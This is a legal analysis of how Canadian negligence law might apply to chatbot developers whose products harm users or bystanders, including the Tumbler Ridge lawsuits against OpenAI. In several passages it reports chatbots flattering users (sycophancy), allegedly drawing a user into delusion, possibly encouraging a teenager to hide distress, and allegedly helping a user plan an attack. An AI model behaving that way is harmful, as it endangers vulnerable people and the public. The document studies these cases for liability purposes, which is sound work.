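OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) estimates the percentage of ChatGPT users who show signs of each of three problems in a given week. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* converted these percentages into numbers of people, based on roughly 800 million weekly users.

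| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

For suicidal planning, the calculation is 800,000,000 × 0.0015 = 1,200,000. The three groups overlap, so adding them would count some people more than once.

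The estimates are also uncertain. OpenAI explains that its system must tolerate some false positives to detect a useful share of the real cases. Because real cases are rare, even a small error rate could inflate the estimate. If the system wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who had no suicidal intent, that would be about 800,000 people, or two-thirds of the 1.2 million unless the company had corrected for the error. The false positive rate is not public.

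The figures also do not show that ChatGPT made anyone worse, since many of these people may have been in distress before they used it. They do not show how many users went on to harm themselves, or how many were minors or Canadians. The boy would need other evidence that the chatbot caused his injury.

A plaintiff would not need a precise number to show foreseeability. Even if OpenAI's estimate were ten times too high, about 120,000 people a week would still be showing signs of suicidal planning in their conversations with ChatGPT, whereas the garage in Paisley had one known joyride in about a decade.

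A claimant injured in 2024 could not use an October 2025 report as direct proof of what the company should have expected at the time. He would look for older documents, including internal ones. OpenAI's August 2025 post would still help him, because OpenAI explains there that it had trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions. The company evidently had that risk in mind by then.

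### Is the output too unpredictable to foresee?

A developer might argue that it cannot foresee what its model will write. The model generates each reply as it goes and can answer the same question differently on different days, and no employee approves the words before the user reads them.

The argument that a chatbot's responses are unpredictable fails in most cases because only the type of harm must be foreseeable. The grain company in *Holian* did not need to foresee that boys would throw its insecticide into someone's car. Similarly, a developer need not foresee the sentence that hurt a distressed user if it should have foreseen that its chatbot might respond badly to distressed users and that some of them would come to harm. The developer's tests are designed to measure that risk, and they can show that some conversations will probably go wrong even though they cannot identify which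 one will be next. Unpredictability may even count against the developer, as the unexplained ruptures did against Dow in *Hollis*.

Unpredictability is a better defence when the type of harm is new. Thiele describes an Ontario man who sued OpenAI in California in 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had convinced him he was a mathematical genius with a dangerous discovery, and that he lost touch with reality for three weeks. OpenAI could point out that its test for conversations involving delusions, psychosis and mania did not exist when it released an updated model on August 15, 2025. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company later ran the test on that model, which avoided prohibited content in 27% of cases. A version released in October did so in 93%.

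The man could reply that OpenAI would have found the problem earlier if it had looked. Anthropic's *Protecting well-being of users* says the company first tested for sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell people what they want to hear, in 2022. This reply is persuasive because the question is what a developer ought to have foreseen. But a developer could know that models flatter users without foreseeing psychosis, so a judge might want evidence that specialists had linked the two before the man's conversations took place.

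### Knowing about a risk and knowing about a user

Knowing that some users are dangerous is different from knowing that a particular user is. The Supreme Court of Canada's *Childs v. Desormeaux* (2006) turned partly on that difference. Desmond Desormeaux probably drank 12 beers in two and a half hours at a New Year's party. A host walked him to his car and asked if he was okay, and he replied, "No problem". He then drove into oncoming traffic, killing one person and paralysing a teenager, Zoe Childs. The hosts knew he was a heavy drinker who had driven drunk before. The Court still held that her injury was not reasonably foreseeable, because the trial judge had not found that they knew, or ought to have known, that he was impaired that night.

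How much this helps a developer depends on what the claimant says it should have done. A chatbot's design and warnings affect every user, so general knowledge of the risk should be enough for a complaint about the design or warnings. A claimant who says the developer should have stopped one particular user will probably need evidence of what it knew, or should have known, about that user.

Developers increasingly have information suggesting that a particular user may be at risk. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reports that OpenAI had begun sending conversations with signs of acute distress to models that apply its safety guidelines more consistently. Anthropic uses a small AI model to scan conversations on its website for signs of suicide risk and shows the user a banner with sources of help. The GPT-6 Astra card describes a safeguard that combines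 warning signs from several conversations.

These systems can detect a problem without any employee reading the conversation. No Canadian court appears to have decided whether an automated flag counts as knowledge by the company. Given the false positives, one flag might be no better than the hosts' knowledge that Desormeaux drank. Repeated flags, or a staff review, would be more like seeing that he was drunk as he went to his car.

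According to OpenAI, as of August 2025 a small team reviewed the conversations of users who seemed to be planning to harm others, and could ban accounts and refer imminent threats to the police. OpenAI did not then refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. Thiele reports that the British Columbia claim over the Tumbler Ridge shootings alleges that employees saw the flagged conversations and that the company had "specific knowledge" of the attacker's plans. The claimants have yet to prove this.

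### The three claims

If the boy in claim A was injured in late 2026, a court would very probably find the harm reasonably foreseeable. The developer should have known that teenagers confide in chatbots, that some are at risk of self-harm, and that safeguards can weaken over long conversations. J. lacked this sort of evidence. A rule restricting the service to adults would probably not change the result, because a company that looks for minors among its users can foresee that it has some. Anthropic, for example, has such a rule, but it also checks for users who mention being under 18 and has been developing a way to detect less obvious signs of age.

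Claim B is weaker because the law treats careless statements differently. The case comment *Deloitte & Touche v Livent Inc* (2018) explains that the loss is foreseeable only if the defendant could have expected the claimant to rely on the statement and that reliance would have been reasonable. According to the law firm Foglers, the Supreme Court applied this rule in *Livent* and held the auditors liable for losses connected with their audit, which shareholders use to oversee management. It did not hold them liable for their work on documents meant to attract investors, because the company had no right to rely on that work for a different purpose.

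The developer in claim B should expect its chatbot to make mistakes. OpenAI reported that its October 2025 model answered 44% of about 4,000 short factual questions correctly and hallucinated, or gave false information, on 52%. Those questions were not about tax, and the model is now old. Published error rates could also hurt the woman's case, because the easier it is to foresee a wrong answer, the less reasonable it may be to rely on the chatbot without checking. Her loss was probably not reasonably foreseeable in the legal sense unless the company had offered the chatbot as a source of tax help.

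In claim C, the bystander would not have to show that the company could have identified her as the victim. The majority in *Rankin's Garage* thought it made no difference whether dangerous driving injured the thief or a stranger, since the same risk threatened both. But she may struggle to prove foreseeability because the company's system flagged only "talk of violence", which could describe a crime novelist or someone venting about a boss. If the flag was automated and nobody followed it up, the company could rely on *Childs* to argue that her injury was not reasonably foreseeable. If an employee had read the conversations and concluded that the user was planning an attack, an injury to somebody within his reach would be reasonably foreseeable. She would still have to overcome the rule on nonfeasance, which was the second reason Zoe Childs lost.

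## Proximity: how close the relationship between developer and user is

A developer does not owe distressed teenagers a duty of care merely because it should have expected them to come to harm. The boy in claim A must also prove proximity, which the Supreme Court has called "a distinct and more demanding hurdle" than foreseeability.

The factors judges consider under *Cooper* include expectations, representations, reliance and the interests involved. Expectations are what each side could fairly count on from the other, and representations include advertising as well as direct statements. A claimant relies on a defendant when she acts differently because of what it said or offered to do. The interest involved may be her body, her property or only her money. Mondaq's *A Lump of Coal for Christmas* notes that *Livent* added any statutory obligations to the list. Other factors may also be considered,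 and the weight of each depends on the case.

Proximity can also exist for one purpose and not another. A developer might owe its users a duty to avoid worsening a mental-health crisis, but no duty to protect them from wrong tax answers.

### What the defendant undertook to do

When a careless statement or service causes only financial loss, proximity depends on what the defendant undertook to do and whether the claimant reasonably relied on it. *Livent* shows how closely judges look at the purpose of the undertaking. Managers at Livent, a theatre company, had falsified its accounts, and its auditor, Deloitte, failed to uncover the fraud. After the company collapsed, its receiver sued Deloitte.

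Deloitte was not liable for its work on the investor documents, which McCarthy Tétrault's *The Supreme Court's Decision in Livent* identifies as a press release and a "comfort letter". Livent argued that better work on these documents, like better work on the audit, would have exposed the fraud sooner. But according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada Partially Upholds Judgment Against Former Livent Auditor*, Deloitte never undertook to help shareholders oversee anyone when it prepared the comfort letter. The Court cut the damages to $40.4 million, less than half the trial award.

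The claimant must also show that she gave up a better course of action because she relied on the defendant's undertaking. Damages then return her to the position she was in before she relied on it. The woman in claim B would need evidence that she would otherwise have hired an accountant, for example, or filed a different return.

### When the claimant could have protected itself by contract

In *1688782 Ontario Inc. v. Maple Leaf Foods Inc* (2020), the Supreme Court of Canada held, five to four, that Maple Leaf owed no duty of care to Mr. Sub franchisees over the sales, profits and goodwill they claimed to have lost after a meat recall. Maple Leaf had recalled sliced meats in August 2008 after a listeria outbreak at one of its plants. Mr. Sub, a sandwich chain, required its franchisees to buy certain meats only from Maple Leaf, and they went without them for six to eight weeks. One franchisee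 brought a class action for itself and 424 other restaurants. Each franchisee had a contract with Mr. Sub, which had its own contract with Maple Leaf, but none had a contract with Maple Leaf directly.

The franchisees pointed to the company's public motto, "We Take Care". The majority replied that any undertaking behind it was made to consumers about their health and did not cover restaurants' business interests. The franchisees also had not changed their plans in reliance on the motto, because their agreements already required them to buy the meat.

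The majority then reasoned that the franchisees could have protected themselves by buying insurance or asking Mr. Sub for permission to use another supplier, but had done neither. In its view, businesses linked by a chain of contracts should not use negligence law to escape the way those contracts divide risk. Justice Karakatsanis, writing for the dissenters, considered protection by contract illusory because Mr. Sub used a standard form contract and could refuse any request for a new supplier.

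Maple Leaf had also run a telephone hotline for franchisees and sent representatives to discuss their concerns. The majority thought this contact was relevant, if at all, to foreseeability and did not establish proximity. A developer could make the same argument against a business customer. If a fault in the model cost the study app's owner a month of subscriptions, the owner would probably have to rely on its contract, even if the developer's staff had often been in touch.

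The reasoning about contracts is much weaker against the boy and the woman. The majority contrasted commercial dealings with consumer purchases and stressed that the franchisee was "not a consumer". People who sign up for a chatbot accept standard terms that they have no practical way to negotiate. But the reasoning about the scope of an undertaking applies to consumers too, and is a serious problem for claim B.

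### Applying the factors to a consumer chatbot

The boy and the woman both have accounts with the company, which holds their contact details and a record of what they typed, and can message either of them. That is already a closer relationship than the one in *Rankin's Garage*. According to the Toronto law firm Gilbertson Davis, the Supreme Court observed in that case that garages have no commercial relationship with car thieves and neither profit from them nor encourage them. A developer wants people to use its chatbot and earns money when they do. Payment makes the commercial relationship clearer, and a subscriber can fairly expect more than a visitor can, but a free account should not defeat proximity, just as it does not defeat the duty to warn.

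Memory and personalised replies bring the parties closer still. If the chatbot used what the boy had told it the week before to shape its answers, those answers were made for him. Hayes describes chatbots as simulating empathy and social presence, and cites a finding that more than a third of British children who seek emotional advice from them compare it to talking to a friend. Tech Policy Press' *UK Laws Do Not Provide Effective Protection from Chatbot Harms* adds that advanced assistants can convincingly take on the roles of therapists and lawyers, and often induce emotional and practical reliance. A court would decide from the evidence whether the company meant to invite that reliance, and design documents about keeping users engaged would help the boy's case.

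The company could answer that nobody there knew the user existed. Wills argues that the law assumes a person who reacts to someone else's activity must know something about it, whereas a language model lets a company react to what a user types without any human knowing. He proposes redefining knowledge so that a company can owe a duty when its model gives individual advice. No Canadian court appears to have adopted this idea. Without it, though, a company could avoid a relationship with its users by automating the conversation, which is hard to reconcile with the purpose of the proximity test.

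The representations can come from marketing. A company that tells parents its chatbot is safe for teenagers has made a claim about the boy's safety to the people most likely to act on it. The woman would need a representation about money, because after *Maple Leaf Foods*, a slogan calling the assistant helpful or reliable would probably be too general to count as an undertaking to protect users' finances.

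Developers' continuing control through updates also counts in the claimants' favour. A drinks manufacturer loses control of a bottle when it leaves the factory, but a developer can change a hosted chatbot at any time. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers backed by the Ministry of Justice, considered updates in its 2026 legal statement, *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. According to A&O Shearman's *AI liability*, the taskforce thinks a company may be more likely to have assumed a duty if it has previously issued updates to address risks of harm. The firm finds this somewhat surprising because it might discourage updates, but notes that a company could instead face liability for failing to fix a known risk. The statement concerns English law, so it could persuade a Canadian judge but would not be binding.

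Under *Rankin's Garage*, the boy's age does not automatically create a duty to protect him. The majority in that case also found no relationship of care, supervision or control between the garage and J. The boy has a better argument than J did, because the company invited him into a conversation and could control its side of it. A company that offers parental controls or accounts for teenagers has also taken on some supervision, though its relationship with him is still far from that of a school or doctor.

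The company would respond by stressing that it has many users and knows little about most of them. Claimants from large, changing groups have had difficulty before. In *Lavender v Miller Bernstein*, investors sued the auditor of the securities dealer that held their accounts. Mondaq's *Auditor Liability Revisited* lists regular changes in the dealer's clients and accounts among the factors in the Ontario Court of Appeal's decision. In a judgment reproduced by BC Injury Law, a British Columbia judge found too little proximity where the plaintiff was one of "a large indeterminate pool of potential patrons" of an establishment called Cheers.

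Both decisions are weaker authority against a user with an account. The investors in *Lavender* had no direct dealings with the auditor, and the plaintiff in the Cheers case was only one of many potential patrons. The boy, however, had exchanged messages with the company's product for weeks. Manufacturers have also owed duties to large numbers of unidentified consumers since 1932. The number of potential claimants matters more in claim B, where judges worry about indeterminate liability.

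Under *Livent*, the judge has to identify the purpose of the company's undertaking, which is not obvious when a chatbot is designed to discuss any subject. The woman would say that its purpose is to answer whatever users ask, including tax questions. The company would say that it undertook to provide a tool for generating text and left users to decide what to do with the results. Her reading is closer to how people use chatbots, but the company's fits *Livent* better because the Court used purpose to limit liability, and a purpose that covers every subject would not limit it. A judge who wanted a middle course could look at what the chatbot did in her conversation. It behaved much more like an adviser if it asked about her income, applied the rules to her figures and told her what to file than if it summarised a tax guide.

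### From the developer's app to downloadable weights

Proximity usually weakens as more businesses come between the developer and the person harmed. It is strongest when the developer runs its own app, because the same company trains the model, writes the advertising, manages the user's account and sees the conversations.

Suppose instead the boy had used the study app built on the developer's model. He might not know whose model it was. The developer would have made him no promises, and the app's owner would have chosen the instructions, the audience and the look of the product. Lack of contact would not by itself defeat a claim for bodily injury, since Donoghue had no dealings with the manufacturer either. The developer might still be able to monitor the model, update it or cut off the app's access. If it had approved the app for use by teenagers, the boy could argue that it had people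 like him specifically in mind.

The woman would lose more if she had put her question to another company's tax service, because the developer's undertaking, if any, would have been to that company. She would do better to sue the tax service. A&O Shearman reports that the taskforce thinks the developer of a model or application is unlikely to count as making a statement to a chatbot's users, and that courts will look mainly at the business using the chatbot. Lenczner Slaght (2024) notes that the duty in *Moffatt* likewise rested on the relationship between a service provider and its consumer.

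A specialised product can be an exception. In *Who is liable if AI goes wrong*, Burges Salmon interprets the taskforce's statement to mean that the developer of a narrowly targeted application is likely to be liable, but that the developer of a general-purpose model is not, in most circumstances, likely to be liable when someone puts the model to an unforeseeable or insufficiently tested use. The taskforce's example of a narrow application is a tool for reading medical scans. Its developer may owe the patient a duty if the developer knew, or should have known, that the tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find difficult to detect. Although the patient never deals with the developer, the tool has one purpose, and everyone involved knows that its mistakes would harm patients.

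The relationship is weakest when a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, for anyone to download. Other people can then run the model on their own computers, retrain it and remove its safeguards. The developer may have no user accounts, no record of conversations and no way to correct downloaded copies. If someone had retrained the model as a companion for lonely teenagers before the boy used it, he would have great difficulty showing a close and direct relationship with the original developer. His case would be stronger if the model had reached him unaltered and the fault had been there on release, because the developer would then be more like the manufacturer of a sealed bottle.

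Wills argues that courts deciding who controls a system should give priority to social aspects of control, such as who understands how it works, over physical ones, such as whose hardware it runs on. A company that ran a study app using downloaded weights on its own servers would have physical control, but its staff might understand the model far less well than the people who trained it. On Wills's approach, the developer would not escape responsibility just by handing over the files. That seems right when the harm comes from a hidden flaw in the model, but less convincing when it comes from a change the developer neither made nor knew about.

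Control can also shift between a company and its users. The taskforce expects developers' liability to become more likely as their systems do more without human input, according to Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*. If the woman had asked an AI agent to prepare and file her return, she would have had fewer chances to notice a mistake, and the company would have offered to do a task for her, not just answer a question. That offer is much closer to the kind of undertaking *Livent* requires.

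*Acting with AI* (2026), a paper on liability for AI agents, proposes dividing fault among developers, deployers and users according to who controlled the means, who relied on whose expertise, and who departed from the shared task. It argues that general foreseeability can help establish some duty but cannot settle how to share the blame. Control and reliance are also relevant to proximity, but a Canadian judge would have to find that each defendant owed a duty before dividing fault among them.

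### Notices, disclaimers and exclusion clauses

Chatbot companies use two kinds of wording to limit their liability. A disclaimer is a statement about the product, such as that it makes mistakes and users should check its answers, and is relevant to whether the company owes a duty of care. An exclusion clause is a contract term under which the user gives up some or all of her right to compensation, so it can defeat a claim even if the company owes a duty.

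Disclaimers have mattered in this area of law since *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), the House of Lords decision that opened the way to claims for careless statements. The claimant lost because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility". Under *Livent*, a disclaimer can narrow what the company undertook to do and make the user's reliance less reasonable. Barry Sookman, a lawyer quoted in National Magazine, asks whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system's advice when you know that such systems can be unreliable.

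The answer probably depends on how the notice compares with everything else the company told the user. Outer Temple, a London barristers' chambers, gives the example of a health app that mistakes a cancerous mole for a harmless skin tag. It doubts that a generic disclaimer would protect the developer if the user relied on that diagnosis and did not see a doctor, because the app had given an opinion on the user's particular case. The woman could make the same argument about a confident answer that used her own figures, but her claim is harder because she lost only money and could have checked the answer. Small print under every reply may not be decisive, but if the tax answer itself came with a prompt to consult an accountant, she would find that very hard to overcome.

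The taskforce thinks a provider may be less likely to be treated as the maker of a statement if it clearly labels the output as AI-generated and says it does not review that output. But the provider may still make implied representations about the tool's development, testing or accuracy. She could therefore complain instead that the company implied its chatbot was fit to answer tax questions when its own tests showed otherwise.

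A disclaimer does less to weaken the boy's claim, because reliance is only one factor in a claim for physical injury and a general notice about mistakes does not address the danger he faced.

Exclusion clauses come under the test in *Tercon Contractors v British Columbia* (2010), in which a construction company sued the province for awarding a highway contract to an ineligible bidder. O'Byrne, in *Assessing Exclusion Clauses*, explains that the Supreme Court was unanimous about the framework, although the judges disagreed about how to interpret contracts. The court asks:

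1. whether the clause, properly interpreted, covers what happened;
2. if so, whether it was unconscionable when the parties made the contract;
3. if it was not, whether an overriding public policy outweighs the very strong public interest in enforcing contracts.

The majority in *Tercon* stopped at the first question because the clause did not clearly cover the province's conduct. Justice Binnie, dissenting, considered all three. TDS Law's *Talkin' Tercon* reports that he saw nothing unconscionable in a sophisticated contractor accepting a broad exclusion. A person who clicks "agree" to use a chatbot is in a different position. In a 2020 case about Uber's arbitration clause, the Supreme Court explained that a term is unconscionable if unequal bargaining power has produced an improvident bargain, and that this can happen with standard-form contracts. A court might enforce a clause capping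 damages for a wrong answer from a free service, but would be much less likely to enforce one that removed all compensation for serious bodily injury.

A court might refuse on public policy grounds to enforce a limitation clause if the company had concealed a danger. *Maple Leaf Foods* describes how Dow Chemical sold resin for natural-gas pipelines knowing that it tended to crack and could cause explosions. Alberta's Court of Appeal did not let Dow rely on its limitation clause, and Binnie used the case in *Tercon* to illustrate the third question, which concerns public policy. A developer that hid alarming test results from its users would risk losing the protection of its clause in the same way.

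Consumer protection law also helps, though it varies by province. Ontario's Consumer Protection Act, 2002, which the legislature voted in 2023 to replace, implies a promise that services will be of reasonably acceptable quality and voids any term that removes it. This could give the woman a claim in contract, but the Act does not directly strike out a clause excluding liability for negligence. The Act covers agreements to supply services for payment, so someone with a free account might have to argue that her data counted as payment. Quebec goes further by barring merchants from excluding responsibility to consumers for their own acts, and its Civil Code bars anyone from excluding liability for bodily or moral injury.

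The boy has an additional answer because he is 16. Courts generally will not enforce a contract against a minor unless it is for necessaries or otherwise benefits him, and giving up the right to sue for an injury does not benefit him. British Columbia's Infants Act makes most minors' contracts unenforceable against them. A parent's consent may not help the company. In *Wong v Lok's Martial Arts Centre* (2009), a British Columbia judge held that a mother could not sign away her son's right to sue in negligence before he was hurt. The boy would still have a relationship with the company without the contract, since proximity does not depend on a contract.

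### Why the boy has the easier case

Suppose the boy's injury also costs him $40,000 in wages. If the company is liable, he can recover that sum because it follows from an injury to his body. The woman has lost the same amount, but hers is pure economic loss, and the Supreme Court of Canada wrote in *Maple Leaf Foods* that there is no general right to protection against that. Negligence law readily protects bodily integrity, mental health and property, but it is slower to protect wealth, partly because people in a market economy cause each other financial losses all the time by competing.

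| | Claim A: the injured boy | Claim B: the woman who lost $40,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Interest at stake | Bodily integrity and mental health | Money only |
| Role of undertaking and reliance | Relevant, along with other factors | Decisive |
| Best evidence of closeness | Weeks of personal conversation; features or promises aimed at teenagers | An answer based on her own figures; any promotion of the chatbot for tax |
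| General-purpose design | Little obstacle if the company knew that teenagers confided in it | Makes it hard to show an undertaking about tax |
| Notice to check answers | Does not address the danger | May make reliance unreasonable |
| Exclusion clause | Probably unenforceable against a minor | May limit or defeat the claim |

*Cooper* listed foreseeable physical harm to the claimant among the situations where courts had already found proximity, but after *Rankin's Garage* the boy cannot rely on that alone. He would probably establish proximity on a full analysis, because he had an account and weeks of personal conversation, and the company could change its product at any point. His weakest point is that the company might say it only failed to rescue him from a crisis that began elsewhere.

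The woman would probably fail on these facts. She has the same kind of account as the boy and the same direct contact with the company, but under *Livent* neither is enough without an undertaking that covered her tax affairs.

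## Self-harm, and harm done by users to other people

In claims A and C, someone chose the act that caused the injury. The boy harmed himself, and the user attacked the bystander. Courts hesitate to hold a company liable in such cases because the person who acted usually bears most of the blame, and because a duty to stop him would require the company to watch people and interfere with their choices. In *Childs v Desormeaux*, the Supreme Court of Canada called the common law "a jealous guardian of individual autonomy". The Court was referring both to people who take risks and to onlookers, who are generally free not to get involved.

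A deliberate act does not always rule out liability. In *Reeves v Commissioner of Police* (1999), the House of Lords held the London police partly responsible after a prisoner hanged himself in his cell. The police knew he was a suicide risk and accepted that they owed him a duty, so they could not escape liability by pointing to the very act they were supposed to prevent. But police have almost complete control over someone in a cell, far more than a chatbot company has over its users.

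### Creating a danger and failing to prevent one

Whether an AI developer owes a duty of care depends largely on what the claimant says it did wrong. Under *Childs*, foreseeability alone may establish a duty when the defendant's overt act directly causes physical harm. If the claimant alleges a failure to act, they must also show a special link between the parties. A defendant does not owe a duty merely because it could have intervened when someone was in danger or had become a danger to others.

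Zoe Childs argued that this rule did not apply because the hosts had created the risk by organising a party where people drank. The Court disagreed. Guests had brought their own alcohol, and the hosts had served only three-quarters of a bottle of champagne, in small glasses at midnight. The party itself put no road user at risk, and her real complaint was that the hosts had let a guest drink and then drive.

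A developer could argue that it is a similar host, providing a place to talk and leaving users to decide what to do afterwards. The comparison is weak because a chatbot takes part in the conversation. If it encouraged the boy to hide his distress from his parents, the company's own product added to the danger.

A missing safeguard is harder to classify, although the Ontario Court of Appeal treated leaving one out as an overt act in *Price*, the case about the stolen handgun. The clearest case of nonfeasance would be if the chatbot responded well throughout, but the company learned that a user was in danger or dangerous and did nothing.

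### When someone has to step in

In *Childs*, the Court described three situations in which a defendant may have to take positive steps to protect someone:

- The defendant attracts people to an obvious danger that it has created or controls. A boat's captain must take reasonable care to rescue a passenger who falls overboard, and the operator of a dangerous inner-tube race must turn away people who cannot take part safely.
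- The defendant supervises a vulnerable person, as parents and teachers do.
- The defendant performs a public function, or runs a business that carries responsibilities to the public at large.

The Court looked for what these three situations had in common rather than treating them as strict categories. In each, the defendant had helped to create or control the risk, and people reasonably relied on the defendant for protection. The Court also considered how far a duty would intrude on anyone's autonomy. The party hosts fitted none of the situations, because a house party is not a high-risk sport, the guests were not in the hosts' care, and nobody expected the hosts to monitor drinking on the public's behalf. Lower courts still follow this reasoning. According to Mondaq, a Nova Scotia judge applied it to another house party in 2025.

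### What the bar cases add

Bars are the best-known example of a business with responsibilities to the public. In *Jordan House v Menow* (1973), the staff of an Ontario hotel knew Menow as a regular who drank too much, and had instructions not to serve him unless a responsible person was with him. They served him anyway, then put him out to make his own way home along a highway, where a car hit him. The Supreme Court held the hotel one-third responsible. According to UBC Wiki, a bar's duty includes taking reasonable steps to stop a drunk customer from driving.

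The Court extended the duty to other road users in *Stewart v Pettie* (1995). Stuart Pettie drank heavily at an Edmonton dinner theatre and then crashed his car, leaving his passenger, Gillian Stewart, quadriplegic. The Court reasoned that "the same problem" endangers the customer and the people he may meet on the road (quoted in Alexi's *What is the duty of care owed by a commercial liquor provider*). Stewart still lost, because she and another companion at the table were sober and knew how much Pettie had drunk, so the staff could reasonably assume that one of them would drive. An Alberta judge later noted that *Stewart* requires something more than the special relationship between a bar and its customers before the bar must act (Alexi, *Can a commercial host be held liable*).

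Chief Justice McLachlin explained in *Childs* why bars have duties that party hosts do not. Bar staff count drinks to charge for them, and regulators can require them to learn the signs of intoxication. Legislatures license the sale of alcohol, so the public expects sellers to take precautions. Bars also profit from serving too much, while the drinker, taxpayers and sometimes strangers on the road bear the consequences.

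A chatbot company resembles a bar in some of these ways. It can scan conversations automatically, far more easily than a host can watch a crowded room. If it earns more from longer use, it has a reason to keep a distressed user talking. But no Canadian licensing scheme sets out when chatbot companies must cut a user off, and most conversations carry no risk at all. A bar knows that every drink it sells further impairs the customer. The boy would need evidence that long conversations had a comparable effect on vulnerable users.

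### The duty to a user who harms himself

The company invited the boy to use the chatbot and controlled how it responded. His case therefore resembles those in which a defendant invited people into danger, but the danger in those cases was obvious, unlike a chatbot's. A judge might therefore prefer to rely on a manufacturer's continuing duty to warn, which the Court in *Childs* regarded as closely related to the duty in the invitation cases. The boy's age and the company's superior knowledge would support either argument.

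Supervision is a weaker basis for a duty of care. A teacher has formal authority over a student and sees him every day, whereas the company can only restrict a user's account. The argument would be stronger if the company had promised to alert parents to signs of crisis, but the user would still have to prove that the harm was foreseeable. Mondaq (2020) discusses a case in which party hosts had a paternalistic relationship with their guests but owed no duty, because nothing suggested that the claimant would come to harm walking home.

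*Jordan House* is probably the most helpful case for him. The hotel owed Menow a duty of care, even though he was mainly a danger to himself, because it had sold him the drink and knew his habits. If the chatbot had deepened the boy's distress over several weeks, and its memory held a record of his decline, the company would have contributed to his condition and known about it, as the hotel did. On this reasoning, abruptly banning a distressed teenager might not be safe either, since part of the hotel's mistake was putting Menow out on the road.

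Autonomy is also less of an obstacle in claim A than it was in *Childs*. The guest in *Childs* was an adult who had chosen to drink, whereas the boy is 16 and in distress. Much of what he wants from the company would not restrict him, such as changing the chatbot's replies, stopping it from agreeing with his worst thoughts and showing him how to reach a crisis line. Contacting his parents or the emergency services against his wishes would be more intrusive, and a judge might well accept a duty to conduct the conversation carefully without accepting a duty to call anyone.

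The boy would therefore be wise to focus on what the chatbot said and how the company designed it. If he could show only that the company noticed a crisis it had not worsened, he would need one of the special relationships in *Childs*, and the result would be much less certain. The company would have a stronger autonomy argument against an adult in the same position, although a judge might doubt how freely someone acts during a suicidal crisis.

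### Canadian law on warning about dangerous people

The bystander in claim C argues that the company should have warned the police about somebody else. The leading Canadian decision on such warnings is *Smith v Jones* (1999). A defence lawyer had hired a psychiatrist to assess a man who had attacked a prostitute in Vancouver. The man described a plan to kidnap, rape and kill prostitutes, and the psychiatrist thought he was likely to attack again. The lawyer told the psychiatrist that the interview was privileged, so the psychiatrist asked the courts whether he could disclose it.

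The Supreme Court held that public safety can override even solicitor-client privilege, the legal protection for confidential communications between lawyers and clients. A judge considers whether there is a clear risk to an identifiable person or group, whether the risk is of serious bodily harm or death, and whether the danger is imminent. The Court allowed the psychiatrist to disclose the danger but did not decide whether he would have been liable for keeping quiet. A company could not easily claim that confidentiality prevented it from reporting a threat that met those conditions, though privacy law may limit how much it can disclose about less serious threats. The bystander would need other authority to show that the company had a duty to report anything.

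She might look to *Tarasoff v Regents of the University of California* (1976), in which a patient told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman, and later killed her. California's highest court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

Canadian courts have moved in that direction without fully adopting the rule. In *Wenden v Trikha* (1991), a patient left an Alberta hospital and crashed into another driver's car. The judge accepted that a psychiatrist could owe a duty to someone a patient seriously endangered, if the relationship between the psychiatrist and that person was close enough. He nevertheless dismissed the claims against the hospital and the psychiatrist. In *Ahmed v Stefaniu* (2006), the Ontario Court of Appeal upheld a jury's verdict against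 a psychiatrist who had ended a man's involuntary detention weeks before he killed his sister. That appeal was mainly about carelessness and causation, so it offers limited help on whether a duty exists.

In *Jane Doe v Metropolitan Toronto Police* (1998), police knew that a serial rapist was climbing onto balconies to enter women's apartments in one part of Toronto, and they decided not to alert the women who lived there. The judge found that the police owed Doe a duty to warn her, and the Supreme Court later cited the case in *Childs* as an example of responsibilities that come with a public function. The group at risk was small, and the police could have identified it.

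These decisions would only partly help the bystander. Psychiatrists examine their patients and are trained to assess danger, and some can have a patient detained. Protecting the public is part of a police force's job. A chatbot company has neither role, although its written record of what a user said may be more complete than any therapist's notes. The bystander would also have to explain whom the company should have warned about, or at least whom it should have told. A flag for "talk of violence" that named no target or place would fall well short of the information in *Doe*.

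### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

The lawsuits over Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, raise the same problem as claim C, but with much more detailed facts. In June 2025, OpenAI's safety system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations about gun violence, and the company banned the account. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI considered alerting the police but did not. According to McIntyre, it had concluded that the threat did not meet its threshold for doing so. Global News reports that Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second account, even though OpenAI had a system for flagging people who repeatedly broke its rules.

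On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School, where she killed five students and an educational assistant before killing herself. After the shooting, OpenAI told the RCMP, the national police force, about her ChatGPT use. In April its chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for the company's failure to tell the police about the banned account, but such an apology is not an admission that the law required a warning.

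Cia Edmonds sued in the British Columbia Supreme Court on March 9, for herself and her daughters Maya Gebala and Dahlia. Maya, who was 12, had been hit in the head and neck and has a catastrophic brain injury. CTV News reports that, according to the claim, about 12 employees saw an imminent risk of serious harm and recommended calling the police, but OpenAI's leaders refused. Nobody has proved those allegations, and the court does not appear to have ruled on duty of care.

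The plaintiffs try to avoid the nonfeasance rule in two ways. First, according to extracts in Tumbler RidgeLines' *Cia, Maya and Dalia file lawsuit against OpenAI, makers of ChatGPT*, they call the chatbot a "pseudo-therapist" and argue that OpenAI therefore had to report clear and imminent dangers to people "identified with reasonable specificity". Second, they accuse OpenAI of "misfeasance", meaning that it acted wrongfully and did not merely fail to act. They allege that the company gave ChatGPT harmful information without adequate safeguards, and that the chatbot then helped Van Rootselaar plan an attack.

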